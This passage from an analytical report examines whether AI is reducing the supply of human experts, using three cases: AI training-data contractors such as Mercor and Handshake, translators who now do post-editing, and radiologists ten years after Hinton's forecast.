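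Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The interviews show that displaced professionals are a real part of this workforce, but not how large a part. Unhappy workers may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. In an excerpt that Longreads published, Dzieza grants that workers who are fast, lucky and suitably qualified "can make decent money".

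The market can give displaced professionals, such as copywriters who write model answers, a way to keep using their skills when projects are available. It can't do this for people who haven't already acquired those skills.

### Whether the market produces experts or only uses them

The suppliers select experts and do very little to train them. Mercor interviews candidates, sometimes gives them a written exercise, and runs a background check. Handshake's advantage is its list of people already trained by universities, including 500,000 with PhDs and 3 million with other advanced degrees, according to Lenny's Newsletter. Handshake also offers free lessons, but they are too short to teach a profession such as petroleum engineering. Mchunu (2026), in *58% of Graduates Say They Need Stronger AI Skills*, describes projects of 10 to 45 minutes in which job seekers learn to use AI tools.

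The work might teach contractors something. A young lawyer who writes rubrics has to spell out what makes a contract good, and other workers review the result. But the reviewers check whether the rubric meets the project's rules, while a partner in a law firm would explain what the young lawyer had overlooked and be there to help with the next contract. Contractors often don't know who the client is or how their work will be used, so they rarely find out whether their judgement was right.

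An economist might argue that the suppliers do not need to train anyone, because if AI companies pay lawyers $400 an hour, more people will want to become lawyers and law schools will expand to teach them. Something similar has already happened with people who were qualified to begin with. Mercor grew from a handful of contractors to tens of thousands within about two years, and higher rates can bring in retired doctors or persuade physicists to work some evenings.

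Producing a new expert takes far longer. An American lawyer typically needs seven years of university before practicing, and a dermatologist needs at least twelve years of university and hospital training. Someone who starts now will qualify between 2033 and 2038. Contractors' projects often last weeks, and nobody can say whether AI companies will still need dermatologists in 2038 or what they will pay them, so a sensible student would give that income little weight. The average income is also small. Pay for ten hours a week is a useful supplement to a professional salary, but it would not repay the cost of medical school.

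The supplier and the contractor share the money, and the hospital or law firm that trained the contractor for years gets none of it. In American dermatology, applicants already outnumber training posts, so higher pay would mainly increase the number of applicants. If firms cut junior posts because AI does the routine work, graduates could face the same shortage in professions that now have enough posts.

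High pay could still help if AI companies tied it to training. They might, for example, fund junior posts in specialities they expect to need, or sign contracts long enough for someone to plan a career around. So far, most contracts are short and not tied to training.

### Whether the demand will last

An expert may never need to teach a model the same thing twice. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, accepts this in principle but argues that each generation of models needs harder tasks, so demand keeps growing. Handshake, which sells training data, already sees a way to reach $2 billion in revenue and predicted in a job advert that spending on such data would rise three to five times.

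Training environments could reduce the need for people more directly, because a model can practise in one many thousands of times without a person rating each attempt. Surge found that training in a simulated customer-support department also improved results on tasks and tests outside it, so suppliers may not have to build an environment for every job. Handshake is developing an automated grader called Gandalf.

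Someone still has to build the environment. To teach a model a task in the oil industry, Handshake first finds people who have done it, then recreates their files and software and decides how to score the result. Ooak, a Paris start-up, skips some of that labour by licensing real companies' data to build its simulated workplaces, which may remove the need for some of the role-play that Mercor pays for. Ooak has passed $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026).

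Demand has not fallen yet. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $35 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion in October 2026, the same period in which environments spread. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's revenue, also annualised, rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans an office in Asia and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers. There is also plenty of work that nobody has turned into tests. In the evaluations it examined, Mercor found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions.

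But the experts' share of revenue can shrink even as revenue keeps rising. Mercor, which bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds environments, in July 2026, expects to keep a growing share of what customers pay. Its gross margin, the share left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. Contractors now receive about 67 cents of each dollar of revenue and would get at most 44 cents in 2030.

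Mercor also expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from businesses that want to test and train AI on their own work. Experts would then spend more of their time on tasks such as checking whether an AI agent follows one bank's procedures, and less on supervising the frontier models themselves. Total pay to contractors can still grow under these forecasts, but only if Mercor's revenue rises by more than half.

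## Translation, where machines arrived first

Translators have worked alongside usable machines for longer than most professionals have. Google launched its free translation service in 2006 and a phone app in 2010. The service moved to neural networks in 2016, and large language models improved machine translation again from late 2022. The profession therefore offers early evidence on whether people keep training for a job once a machine does the ordinary part of it, a question the contractor market leaves open.

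### What Google Translate did to translators' jobs

The fullest study of the early period is a 2025 paper by the economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States, using local interest in Google Translate to estimate how much people relied on it. After 2010, employment of translators and interpreters grew more slowly in the places that took it up most. Frey estimates that this amounted to about 28,000 fewer new jobs between 2010 and 2023 than otherwise expected. In the same places, employers advertised fewer jobs that required Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the drop was smaller in IT and engineering.

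Simply comparing places could mislead. A city where many people search for Google Translate may also have more recent immigrants or a shrinking publishing industry, and either could affect translators' work regardless of the software. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people in a place use Google Translate but affects translators' jobs only through that use. If jobs still fall where this factor increases use, other differences between places become a less likely explanation. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where Google Translate should make no difference, to see whether the method finds an effect anyway.

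This is fairly convincing evidence that machine translation reduced the number of jobs for translators, but the size of the loss is less certain. Translators deliver their work by email, so a translator in Ohio may lose a job when a company in California switches to Google Translate, and a comparison of local markets would not capture that loss. The 28,000 figure also depends on a guess about how many jobs there would have been without the software.

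Most of the jobs in that estimate were never created in the first place, so the estimate is consistent with a growing profession. The number of American translators and interpreters rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, according to official figures cited by Michigan Public (2024).

*Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* uses data from a large freelancing platform around the time Google switched to neural networks for translation. The number of translation jobs dropped considerably in the languages the new system covered, and standardised work was affected more than creative work.

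Nearly all of this happened before large language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so only the last year or so of the period Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied could show its effect. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) is the best summary of what came next. Translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak, after their numbers fell markedly over the last five years. For the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the average for all jobs. These figures cover only employees. On the main online marketplaces, new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

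The newspaper also dates the slowdown in American translator numbers to around 2010, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 49.4% by 2018 unless much of that growth came early or among freelancers. The profession had still been growing, though too slowly, and is now shrinking. But the recent falls have no comparison group, so some of the decline may have other causes, such as clients leaving the marketplaces.

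### Post-editing as a supervision job

Many of the remaining jobs involve post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. An agency runs a text through translation software and sends the draft to a translator. For each sentence, the translator reads the original and the draft, decides whether they mean the same thing, and leaves the draft alone, repairs it or starts again. The translator also checks that each term is translated the same way throughout and that the whole text reads naturally.

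Suppose a Spanish lease says that the landlord will return the deposit within thirty *días hábiles*, or working days, and the English draft says "thirty days". An editor who reads only the English will miss the error because the sentence is fluent. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking properly means examining both texts at once, which is "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

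Yet agencies pay as if post-editing took much less effort. One large agency used to offer Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, $5 per minute of video. It pays $1.50 for post-editing, so he would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator said agencies had cut their rates per word by about half. If Rawson is right about the effort, nobody can check thoroughly at these rates without taking a large pay cut, so the agency is in effect paying for a quick read.

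These are a handful of interviews, and some translators find that AI tools save them time on parts of the job, but surveys suggest the discontent is common. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 and compared the answers with earlier surveys in Europe. Quebec translators generally agreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. In a British survey, post-editing made up 23.5% of translators' work on average, and those who did more of it thought their pay less fair and their work a worse fit. In France, 57% of respondents to a 2022 survey refused to do it.

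Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse too, and that less experienced people are taking their place. The newspaper calls this de-skilling, but it differs from the loss Bainbridge described among plant operators because it can happen without any individual getting worse. The veterans have stopped checking the machine's work, so the average skill of the people who do check it falls. In principle an agency could reverse this by paying more, but some clients are dropping the human editor altogether.

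There is only indirect evidence on whether years of post-editing also weaken a translator's own skill. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268. They found that relying heavily on generative AI, especially for tasks that call for expertise, weakened translators' sense of professional identity. They asked about satisfaction, recognition and status, but did not test how well anyone translated.

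### Where new translators would come from

A beginner could plausibly learn something from post-editing. Correcting drafts is practice at comparing two texts, and a good draft shows solutions the beginner might not have found. But the beginner sees the machine's solution before trying to find one, and so gets no practice at translating from scratch. Someone also has to point out the errors the beginner missed, and an agency that pays for a quick read has little reason to provide that feedback.

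Bowker and Rodrigues describe a more basic problem. AI tools now translate more and more of the general or straightforward texts that trainees used to learn on. The tools may also outperform a student or a new graduate, which gives employers less reason to hire one.

AI has made some experienced translators less willing to supervise students. Of the 48 respondents in Quebec who felt able to supervise a placement, 13 said AI had made them unwilling to do it and 10 said they were less willing. Another 18 were as willing as before, and seven were more willing. The sample is tiny, but supervision matters in Quebec because a degree counts towards the title of certified translator only if it includes a placement.

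Nearly half the survey's respondents had worked as translators for more than twenty years, and only 2.2% for less than two. Asked whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% said yes and 17.8% were undecided. But only 175 of about 2,750 members finished the survey, worried members may have been more likely to answer, and some who are thinking of leaving may stay. In Britain, 66% of respondents expected to stay in the profession for the next five years. Job prospects for newcomers, however, are not encouraging. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, has announced that it will cut its workforce by 25% by 2030.

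The evidence on enrolment is thinner. Bowker and Rodrigues say that fewer students are registering for translation degrees in Canada, citing a news report about the University of Ottawa suspending its programmes. That report dates from May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, which is too soon for ChatGPT to explain much of the decline. Enrolment in foreign-language courses at American universities had already peaked around 2009 and fallen through the following decade.

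Machine translation may still have contributed to the older decline in enrolments. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found evidence that Google Translate was reducing employers' demand for language skills from 2010 onwards, and students may have noticed. Tuition costs and a general drift away from the humanities could also explain the decline. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the comparison of local markets using enrolments instead of jobs.

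Universities could replace some of the lost practice with simulated translation bureaus, in which students run a mock agency and translate, revise and post-edit as if for clients. Bowker and Rodrigues recommend this but warn that it takes a lot of staff time. They also point to public subsidies in Canada that cover up to half the cost of a young employee in a business, or 70% in a non-profit organisation. These subsidies more directly address employers' reluctance to train people.

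### Moving to specialised work

A more hopeful view is that machines take the ordinary texts and translators move on to harder ones. The freelancing data fit this view, since creative jobs held up better than standardised ones. So does an example from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted on the blog Chemjobber (2023), of a translator who works on legal documents in English and Spanish. She has to understand the legal systems on both sides of the Atlantic, and some courts and government agencies require an expert human translator to sign off on the result, which protects the work however good the machines become.

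Translators are counting on specialisation. It was among the most common plans in the Quebec survey, and nearly three quarters of respondents to a similar survey in Belgium and Switzerland already called themselves specialists. A 2026 industry survey found business picking up in entertainment and the arts.

But specialist work has not reliably protected translators from low pay. The translator who reported rate cuts of about half works on legal, financial and academic texts, and Čermoch's subtitles are for the entertainment sector, which is supposed to be growing. If specialised work were absorbing most of the people displaced from general work, American employment and relative pay would probably be higher than they are. These averages may well hide a prosperous minority.

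A smaller profession of specialists might be enough to supervise AI for now, since AI companies buy so little expert time. But most of today's specialists began by translating ordinary texts. Canadian undergraduate programmes are broad and offer few routes into a speciality, so a beginner who can't get general work has no obvious way to become a legal translator.

### Better machines need better judges

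Researchers have paid people to grade machine translation for decades, and the grading has had to change as the machines improved. Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators regrade the best systems from the previous year's Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The professionals saw whole documents and marked each error by type and severity. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to the machines'. Some automatic scores agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. By then, bilingual people giving quick overall marks could no longer detect the important differences between translations.

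WMT now tries to use qualified graders, but the standard varies by language. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists professional translators for Estonian, a mix of linguists, researchers and students for Czech, and a paid "expert crowd" for Russian. In most languages the graders marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

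The graders' ability to separate the best systems also depended on the language. In Icelandic, a human translator scored 87.5, clearly ahead of the best machine, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 77.6. In Italian, four machines finished within a point of one another, and the graders could not tell them apart. Agreement between graders was very high in Egyptian Arabic, with a correlation of 0.96, but many systems had written standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which any speaker would notice. In Chinese, where most of the systems were good, the correlation was only 0.23.

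Human translations ranked in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that included them. The translators were professionals, but their work did not get the extra checking that a sworn or published translation gets. Some of the grading was also poor. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results found made-up words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. When she regraded 40 documents herself, Gemini still beat the human translator.

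Giving graders more time helps a great deal. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) regraded eight English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 round, one of them human, using two groups of graders who were not under time pressure. The first group, 13 professional translators, used a more detailed grading scheme. The second, fluent in-house evaluators who were not required to have translation experience, used WMT's own scheme.

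| Graders | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Distinct quality levels among 8 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's graders | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

So professionals can still tell strong systems apart, at least 2024 systems in one language pair. But the in-house evaluators achieved most of the improvement without professional training, which suggests that care and time mattered more than expertise. The professionals did contribute different judgments. They narrowly ranked the human translation first, while the other two groups ranked it third, and they found the best machine translations more accurate than the human one but less fluent. Their different grading scheme may explain part of this. Five of the six authors work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight,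 though it came fifth with both the professionals and WMT's graders.

The drawback is that professionals are slower. At their median pace, they would need about 420 hours to make their nearly 4,000 judgements, compared with 38 hours at the speed of WMT's graders.

For 2026, WMT adopted a cheaper improvement and had graders look at several translations of the same passage side by side. A grader who finds an error in one translation knows to look for it in the others, and only needs to read the original once. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with professional English-to-Japanese translators in which showing three translations at a time cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54 and the average gap between two graders' scores from 20 points to 17.

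Graders in the same trial ranked the human translation between third and fifth out of ten, depending on how many translations they saw at once. WMT's graders in 2025, who were also professional translators or linguists, had ranked the human translation first on the same test. Two groups of qualified people therefore disagreed about whether the best machines had overtaken a professional translator.

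The 2026 results shift back towards human translators. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores from WMT's published grades by 383 graders. Human translation from scratch came first overall, and post-edited machine translation came second or eighth, depending on whether scores were averaged by document or by passage. Human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs studied, so the overall ranking does not compare all entries on the same texts. An AI grader described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) instead placed post-editing at the top and human translation from scratch in the middle of the table. It may be marking translators down for departing from the structure of the original, which often makes a translation read well.

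WMT is commissioning less translation from scratch. WMT (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output when producing reference translations, the example answers used to compute some automatic scores. Many language pairs have no human reference at all. Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes by having seven AI models translate each document and using automatic scores to select the best version. For about 145 of 3,277 documents, the selected translation was in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh.

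A language detector fixed that. A second fault appeared only when people graded the results. On about a third of the passages, the translation selected using automatic scores came from one of the weaker models, and graders rated these translations 14 to 17 points below those from the best systems. One of those models had received a higher automatic ranking than both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

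## Radiology, where the predicted collapse did not come

Many people expected machines to take over the ordinary work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, as they had taken over that of translators. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

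The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists by 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American employment in radiology is projected to grow another 5% by 2034, according to official figures cited in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

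### A growing profession that is short of people

British figures are unusually complete because every NHS radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The census puts the shortage of consultants, the fully trained specialists, at 32%. The College represents radiologists and has an interest in a high estimate, but British departments also missed the 28-day reporting target for more than a million scans in 2024/25.

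In the United States, a national system matches medical graduates to radiology training posts at hospitals. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) counts 1,478 posts this year, nearly 5% more than in 2025, including posts in interventional radiology, in which doctors carry out procedures guided by scans. All but 35 of this year's posts were filled. The table's figures for British training posts come from *‘Grim’ career prospects*, an article on Doctors.net.uk.

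| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | up about 10% in ten years | consultants up 3.9% a year, 2020–2025 |
| Scans | caseload up 25%, 2018 to early 2025 | complex scans up 5.9% a year, 2020–2025 |
| Unmet demand | 7,469 job adverts in May 2026, 1,470 of them more than 60 days old | 2,313 more full-time consultants needed |
| Training posts | 1,241 in diagnostic radiology, 2026 | 356 first-year posts, 2025 |
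| Competition for them | 1,741 applicants | 4,011 applications |

The British ratio of 11 applications per radiology post partly reflects a general shortage of training posts, since emergency medicine had 14. But radiology's ratio was only about four in 2013.

In both countries, the number of scans has grown faster than the number of people who read them. The British growth rates imply about 10% more complex scans per consultant in 2025 than in 2020, although outside companies now read some of these. So even though the profession has grown, it probably has less capacity to look carefully at each scan.

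A shortage does not guarantee a job, either. In 2025, 38% of British departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share in the previous year, because hospitals had run out of money. One radiologist who qualified in March could not find a post until December because hospitals kept cancelling vacancies.

### Why employment held up

In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake. The first is that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. Suppose ten radiologists at a hospital read 1,000 scans a day, and AI lets each read 20% more. The same 1,000 scans would then take between eight and nine radiologists. But if faster reading makes scans cheaper and doctors order 25% more, the hospital needs slightly more than ten.

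This may describe the future better than the past. In Britain, AI has barely sped up reading, so it can't explain much of the growth in scans. The Royal College of Radiologists points to an ageing population, new screening programmes and clinical guidelines that call for more imaging. Emergency departments sent twice as many patients for CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while attendances per head stayed about the same. Radiology was lucky that demand would have risen without AI. The extra scans also need imaging technologists to take them, and the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

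AI has saved little time partly because most of the tools are narrow. A radiologist who uses a program to look for bleeding in a head scan must still check the same images for tumours and fractures. Three quarters of British departments use AI of some kind. In 58% of departments it helps interpret images, but nearly three quarters of those departments say it has not changed their workload. One radiologist told the College that an AI tool slowed down stroke reporting because it was often wrong and radiologists then had to explain why in their reports.

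Software that drafts whole reports could save more. Only 11% of British departments use it, and 24% of those say it has reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI in the census. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, says its software saves close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of reports.

The law also requires a human reader in much of the American market. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, as Quiroz-Gutierrez explains. It is unclear who would be liable if an AI system working alone missed a cancer. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists would immediately lose that income and take on a legal risk that nobody can yet estimate.

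Hinton's second reason is that radiologists do more than read scans. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job only interpreting images. British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, including the 17% they spend reporting alongside trainees. They spend another 16% meeting with other specialists about patients and 10% advising the doctors who request scans.

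These other duties protect the profession less than they seem to. Britain needs roughly 7,200 full-time consultants by the College's estimate and has about 4,900, counting temporary staff. If AI did all the reporting and nothing else changed, the remaining 52% of the work would occupy about 3,800, and the shortage would become a surplus. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that doctors would spend more time on their other tasks. Some would, but a hospital short of money might employ fewer of them instead.

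### Whether the forecast put trainees off

Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists will discourage medical students and worsen the shortage. Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British medical students for a study published in 2020, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

American data show a dip in applicants at about the right time. APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, publishes the number of posts and the ratio of posts to applicants, which together give the approximate number of applicants.

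| Year | Diagnostic radiology posts | Posts per 100 applicants | Implied applicants | Posts left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 | 1,800 | 35 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 | 2,350 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 | 2,150 | 20 |

The number of radiology applicants fell by about a tenth between 2018 and 2020, then rose by nearly a third as it became clear that radiologists were still in demand. It began to fall again after 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. By the 2026 round it was 15.5% below its peak, while the number of applicants for all specialties was down only about 2% since 2023. Francis Deng, a radiologist in Baltimore who follows these figures, thinks uncertainty about AI may be part of the reason, along with the economics of the specialty.

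Some of the second decline may just be students reacting to how hard it had become to get in. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) gives Deng's estimate that 67% of applicants got a post in 2023 and 81% in 2025. In the latest year, radiology applications also fell by less than applications overall.

So Hinton's forecast plausibly discouraged some students, but it hardly affected the supply of radiologists. Even in 2020, programmes filled 97% of their posts. As in dermatology, applicants outnumber posts, so the number of new radiologists depends mainly on how many posts hospitals and governments pay for. The loss would be bigger if the students who stayed away were the ones who would have been best at the job, but that would be hard to see in these figures.

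### What radiologists do with an AI's advice

Having enough radiologists helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by having 180 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's estimated probability of each condition, and whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history.

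The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI's confidence was high and reduced it when confidence was low. Seeing the clinical history did improve their diagnoses.

The economists found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and treated the two estimates as independent when they were not. Suppose a radiologist thinks a hazy patch makes pneumonia 70% likely, and the AI also gives 70%. If the probability was 50% beforehand and the two judgements were independent, together they would raise it to 84%. But if both rest on the same hazy patch, the second adds little and the answer should stay near 70%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give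 a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI advice.

Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite failing in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

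| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, and a large one when it was wrong. A hospital could easily overlook this. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, these figures would give inexperienced readers an accuracy of 77% and very experienced ones 80%. The hospital might conclude that experience hardly mattered, although the experienced readers would catch more than twice as many of the tool's errors. (Only five radiologists were in the most experienced group, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

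The two experiments are compatible, because radiologists can give too little weight to an AI's probability for a chest X-ray and too much to a definite category from a system that has just been right ten times in a row. In both cases they did not know how far to trust the AI. In a 2024 study of 140 radiologists, Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would benefit from its help.

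### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a trial in southern Sweden, tested AI in a working breast screening programme. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images.

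In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload. In early 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
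| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are a better test than the number of cancers found by screening, since some of those would never have caused harm. The difference between the two interval cancer rates could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

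The trial is good news about supervision because radiologists working with AI did better than radiologists alone in real clinical work, which the earlier experiments gave reason to doubt. It also partly fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice, since the AI was mainly used to set how much human attention each case received, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Most of the radiologists had considerable experience, so the trial doesn't show how well novices would supervise the same program.

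The 44% cut in readings is also a smaller threat to jobs than it sounds, because screening mammograms are quick to read. At 50 an hour, the pace the trial's researchers assumed, the 48,444 readings saved come to about 970 hours, or half a year's work for one radiologist.

### General models and reading without a doctor

General-purpose models have improved much faster than the narrow tools that hospitals use. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases in September. Fully qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, diagnosed 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its ordinary web interface and averaged 57% with its high-thinking setting.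 The new model correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for another bowel problem.

In mid-2026 the same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, released a second version with 200 cases. By then Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched radiologists in raw accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main score also accounts for confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this measure radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

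Much of the remaining gap therefore came from guessing, which may be easier to fix than an inability to detect the disease. Meta had already nearly halved one model's rate of made-up answers by getting it to decline more often. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may already be smaller.

These cases are diagnostic puzzles, but radiologists spend much of their day on scans that show nothing wrong or a small change since last year. Developers are building specialised models for that work. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, describes one that drafts reports from the new images, earlier scans and the clinical context. In September *Science* published a paper on a Chinese model that reads many kinds of scan. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls it the first such model at expert level.

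Regulators have allowed software to read medical images without a doctor only in narrow cases. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists.

Hinton's timing was therefore much worse on jobs than on accuracy. His outer limit was ten years, and after ten years general models roughly match radiologists' raw accuracy on one set of hard cases. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases". Those radiologists would need more skill than today's but would have had fewer ordinary scans to learn from.

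### What trainees lose when the easy scans go elsewhere

Trainees learn what normal looks like by reading many normal scans. Healthy anatomy varies, and a radiologist who has seen too little of that variation will mistake harmless differences for disease. Straightforward scans also let trainees work fairly independently early in their training.

Outside companies now read about 28% of British hospitals' CT scans and 24% of their MRI scans, often the simpler ones. In the Royal College of Radiologists' census, 55% of radiology department directors worried that this outsourcing limits training. An AI system that cleared the normal scans first would have the same effect on a larger scale, because it could take them from every hospital at once.

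The shortage makes this harder to fix, because the heavy demand that protects radiologists' jobs also leaves them less time to train their successors. Consultants spend nearly a quarter of their time teaching or supervising, but 83% of directors are concerned that a lack of staff is affecting training. One trainee described getting "very little one-on-one training time with consultants" throughout the programme.

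If trainees still read the easy scans but see an AI's marks on them, they face much the same problem as beginners who post-edit translations. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of an AI highlighting a small spot on a scan. A trainee who looks there first gets less practice at searching the whole image. Polish endoscopists, who were already skilled, found fewer growths without AI after they had become used to working with it.

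So far, training programmes have changed how they fill gaps in trainees' experience more than how trainees read scans. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, researchers used AI to record which conditions each trainee saw every day, then supplied teaching cases for the conditions they had not seen (*Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). This is a sensible use of AI, particularly for rare diseases. But trainees who open a teaching case know there is probably something to find, so these cases are poor practice for deciding that a scan is normal.

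A simple remedy would be for trainees to write their own report before they see the AI's, then compare the two with a consultant. That takes longer than correcting the AI's draft. The College wants hospitals to set aside more lists of scans for training and give consultants protected time to teach, and both would make this easier.

### Whether other fields share radiology's protections

The most unusual protection is the rule that ties payment to a doctor's final read. It keeps radiologists employed even where a hospital believes software would do as well. Few occupations have anything similar. Some courts require an expert human translator, but nobody needs a licence to translate a website or write most software. The rule protects radiologists' jobs better than the quality of their reading, because it requires a physician to sign off the result, and one with 200 scans to read in a night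 can do that while accepting nearly everything the AI suggests.

Growing demand is more common. Cheaper software or legal advice, for example, could lead people to buy much more of either. But the extra work goes to the cheapest provider, which may be a machine. In radiology, demand created jobs for people because the limited abilities of AI tools and the rules on payment kept AI from doing the whole task.

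How radiology training is funded may matter most for the supply of future experts. Trainees make up 32% of the British radiology workforce, and they report real scans while they learn. Public bodies pay the full cost of their posts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but hospitals in England must pay half and sometimes turn posts down. A company that trains a junior programmer or translator usually pays the whole cost, and a competitor can hire that person afterwards. Other fields could adopt public funding for junior posts without medicine's licensing rules, though someone would have to decide how many experts to train.

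These protections could weaken without dramatic cuts. If insurers began to pay for scans that only an AI had read, hospitals could stop replacing radiologists who leave. In Britain, 39% of consultants are likely to retire within ten years, so a hospital with typical staff that stopped hiring would lose about that share of them through retirement alone.

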